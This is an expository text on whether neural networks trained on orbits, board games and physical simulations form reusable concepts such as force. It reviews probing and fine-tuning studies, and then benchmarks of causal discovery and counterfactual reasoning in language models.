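In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens), each giving the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. On solar systems it had not seen, it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in positions that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect.

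To find out what produced these predictions, the researchers developed an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to adopt when several fit its data. To use the probe, researchers train the model a little further (fine-tune it) on many small new tasks and see how it generalises. Unlike the probes in the previous section, this one does not read the model's internal activity.

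The method is easiest to follow with a piece that moves along a row of five squares. The model sees only the moves: left, right or stay. From square 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to square 2. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on some labelled sequences of moves, and have it label new sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores:

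- *Respecting state* measures how consistently the model gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same square.
- *Distinguishing state* measures how far it avoids giving matching labels to sequences that lead to different squares.

A model that gave every input the label 0 would do perfectly on respecting state but fail at distinguishing it. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would score. A transformer trained on these moves always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

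For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers compared the transformer with a model that was given the true state. After fine-tuning, the transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states. It also often gave different answers when the states were similar.

The researchers then tested for force directly. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations, and its other predictions were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated solar systems, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the transformer's predictions yielded five different formulas, all wrong. One was

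F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which contains neither the sun's mass nor the distance. Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

We should not assume that the transformer had adopted the five formulas as laws. The search always returns a formula, and if the prediction errors have no simple pattern, even the best one will be nonsense. But the transformer clearly did not generalise as if it had Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaved as if it had separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

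### Enough of the Othello board

The same researchers trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Every network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing one state from another.

When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it predicted frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The networks also treated two different boards as more alike when both allowed the same moves. They seem to have recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, but not always more than that.

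This is consistent with the findings on Othello-GPT, which used a representation of the board to predict legal moves. A model can use a representation for one task without drawing on it when it learns another. A representation that worked only for predicting moves would be a poor candidate for a concept.

Training on games did help with some other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues had the networks judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the transformer trained on games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the same network without that training. Yet the network without it had scored higher for distinguishing state (0.84). Across models, better probe scores generally went with better performance on such tasks, but a model with a poor score can evidently still have learned something reusable about the board.

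### Could the test have hidden the force?

Fine-tuning changes the model it is meant to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared the transformer before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a simple probe could read the force from the transformer's activity, even for solar systems outside the range of the training data. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe working from the raw positions, so the transformer's processing had made the force much easier to read. After fine-tuning on force, the correlation between the transformer's own predictions and the true force was 0.05.

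The researchers blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. During fine-tuning, the deeper layers lost some of their information about the planets' speed and distance from the star.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the models predicted well, and probes of their activity found very little information about energy (a correlation of about 0.2 at best). Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the model what the test was supposed to detect.

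So the force test shows that any information the original transformer had about force did not help it learn a task in which force was the answer. It does not show that the transformer had no such information. The result counts against a reusable concept of force, but less strongly than it would if fine-tuning had left the original information intact.

### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why a transformer might fail to learn about force. They changed the format of its input, the noise in its training data and the number of past positions it could use.

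The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, each standing for a small interval. At the start of training, nothing indicated which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that even after training, its internal codes for these tokens gave only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86. In these codes, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Without a planet's exact position, a model will have trouble calculating the planet's distance from the sun, and even more trouble calculating the force on it.

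In a simpler task with one dimension, the error in the map followed this pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The researchers avoided this problem by giving the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

This created another difficulty, because when the transformer predicted a long stretch of an orbit, each small error fed into the next prediction, and the predicted planet often ended up in the sun or flew off into space. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the transformer to predict from imperfect ones. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every amount of training data they tried.

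The transformer still seemed to use ellipses rather than force. As the worked example shows, Newton's method needs only the last two positions, so the researchers restricted the transformer to those. The table compares it with a transformer that could use the last hundred:

| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the force from its activity | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Reading the ellipse from its activity | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |
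| Long-range predictions | Less accurate | More accurate |

The model that seemed to use ellipses predicted better, probably because small errors in a few positions matter less when there are a hundred. Someone choosing the more accurate model would have picked the one whose activity represented force less precisely.

The restriction to recent positions is a substantial hint, although the researchers describe it as a minimal assumption that nature follows local rules. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and a model that had to find the laws by itself would not have this help.

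The simulated data also limit what the transformer could have learned. At a given distance, the sun pulled equally hard in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A transformer could represent this force almost perfectly without learning that a heavier star pulls harder.

### What a readable force shows

Liu and colleagues found the force using only linear probes, which take weighted sums of a model's activations. They acknowledge that researchers must know what they are looking for before training such a probe. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the state it detects helps cause the model's behaviour, as Yetman's conditions for representation require.

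Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show that a probe can perfectly read a quantity from a model that doesn't use it. They trained a network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. When they replaced the part of the activity that carried the energy with the corresponding part from a different swing, the network's prediction hardly changed. They got a similar result with Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow trained by other researchers.

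A probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly from twelve other models, but six of them relied on a misleading shortcut. When the shortcut stopped working, those six were right only 14% of the time, while the other six were always right. Liao and Cao's measure of whether a model *used* the quantity predicted these results very well.

A network may need to work out force to predict motion, even if it does not need to work out energy. A pendulum's position and speed already determine what it will do next, so a network can predict its motion without computing its energy. But a transformer given only two positions needs something equivalent to the sun's pull to turn a straight line into an orbit. Researchers could test whether the transformer uses the state that the probe found by altering that state while leaving the position unchanged. In the worked example, doubling the force should move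 the planet's predicted next position from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.940, 0.199). If the prediction did not change, the transformer would probably not be using that state.

A quantity may also be easiest to read in one part of a model but have the most effect in another. *The Observer Effect in World Models* reports that force was easiest to read in one of the transformer's deeper layers. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that in models that generate video, information about physics was easiest to read in the middle layers, but disturbing earlier layers, and sometimes later ones, changed the output most.

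### Inferring hidden facts from scattered clues

The models in these experiments were small and were trained only on orbits, pendulums or board games, so their failures are weak evidence about today's general-purpose language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model was given a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the other times. Most of their answers were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the models were not told that the numbers they had to fill in were forces.

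Language models can sometimes infer a hidden fact that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between several places with made-up names, such as "City 50337", and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked about City 50337, the model could often say that it was Paris, that it was in France, and what people ate there. The prompts contained no examples, and the model did not write out any reasoning.

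In other tasks, models had to learn how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or learn a mathematical function from examples and then describe it in words. They did not succeed reliably, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

This is a better kind of transfer than the orbit transformer showed, because the model used what it had inferred to answer questions quite unlike those in its training. But it had already learned about Paris, so it only had to work out which familiar city would explain the distances, without forming the idea of a new kind of thing.

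Newer models still have some difficulty using structure they have just encountered. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models saw a random walk through a hidden structure, such as a line, and then had to use that structure in another task. Many of the leading reasoning models did markedly better than open-weight models but did not completely solve the task.

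### Finding causes by experiment

Psychologists have long tested children with a machine that lights up or plays music when certain objects are on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and language models a version with four objects, two of which could switch on the machine. Either object was enough under one rule, while the other rule required both. With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, there were 32 possible answers. The learners could test any combination of objects before answering.

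The table shows how many found both the objects and the rule:

| | Either object is enough | Both objects are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| gpt-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| deepseek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The strongest model, gpt-5, was more accurate than the average adult, but the best adults needed fewer tests. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved the two standard versions in every run, so the basic task no longer distinguishes between good models.

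*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) set a much harder test. It gave twelve language models a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, whose output had dropped for a hidden reason. Each model could run 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls would solve the problem. The researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helped little.

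To pass, a model had to recommend a fix that achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement. It also had to explain the problem by identifying the signal that marked the hidden cause, the misleading correlations and the direction of each relevant control's effect. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes.

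Some of the failures had more to do with memory than with causal reasoning. The models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, it passed in 56% of cases, up from 41% in its first run.

Finding a fix was easier than explaining it. Across all the models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tried them fixed 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra (53%), but did badly at explaining what was wrong. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a model has represented the hidden cause, while a correct explanation of a system it has never seen is much better evidence.

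### Counterfactual questions and a test from 1911

A model can learn from the ACED experiments what will happen if it changes a control, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the control had been set differently. Each experiment uses a new batch, so the model never has to work out whether a batch that failed would have succeeded at a higher dose. To do that, it would have to infer the hidden conditions in that batch from the failure, as the rat with the lever would have had to do when no food came.

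According to Chen and colleagues, earlier tests of causal reasoning included counterfactual questions, but usually supplied the evidence as a text, a diagram or a fixed set of data. A language model might answer such questions using methods learned from similar exercises. A simulated system would allow a stricter test, because the researchers know the hidden conditions in every batch. They could rerun the same batch with a different dose and compare the result with the model's answer.

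A model that passed this test would still be dealing with familiar kinds of cause. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, whereas Newton had explained it as a force.

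If the model succeeded and its training data contained no later text, it could not have copied the explanation from people. It would still have had every concept available to a physicist in 1911, including Newton's concept of force. So the test could show that a model can form a new concept of a hidden cause from older ones, but not how it got its first such concept. We would learn less from a failure, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

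### Beyond accurate prediction

The orbit transformer and a chimpanzee that chooses the low cup on a balance beam both make good predictions, and several kinds of internal state could explain why. The force test, like Povinelli's weight tasks, measures whether a learner can transfer what it knows to a different problem.

The fine-tuning results suggest some caution about both tests. A chimpanzee that needs hundreds of trials to master a new task may be learning a new rule, just as the models of exploding stars learned about energy during the test. Researchers can re-examine the original model but not the untrained chimpanzee, so an animal's first few trials of a new task are especially valuable.

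Interventions can separate explanations that make the same predictions when nothing disturbs the usual pattern. If something suddenly pushed a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its last hundred positions would be wrong, because nearly all of them came before the push. Newton's method would work again once it had two positions from after the push. Researchers could try this with Liu and colleagues' two transformers. The experiment would resemble the one in which rats heard a tone they had produced themselves, because in both cases the usual past events no longer reliably predict what comes next.

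Who chooses the intervention also matters. In the machine experiment, when both objects were necessary, 69% of the adults who designed their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests and saw the same results. Comparisons between species or models can therefore be unfair if only some learners can choose what they test.

Internal evidence is most useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, the experiment on mice that searched for water left open whether the mice represented a site as active or only counted their failures there. Researchers could look inside a model for both the representation and the count, and change one at a time. They could also increase the internal state that represents force in an orbit model. If the model then predicted both a tighter orbit and a faster fall for a dropped stone, it would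 be using one representation of force for two different problems.
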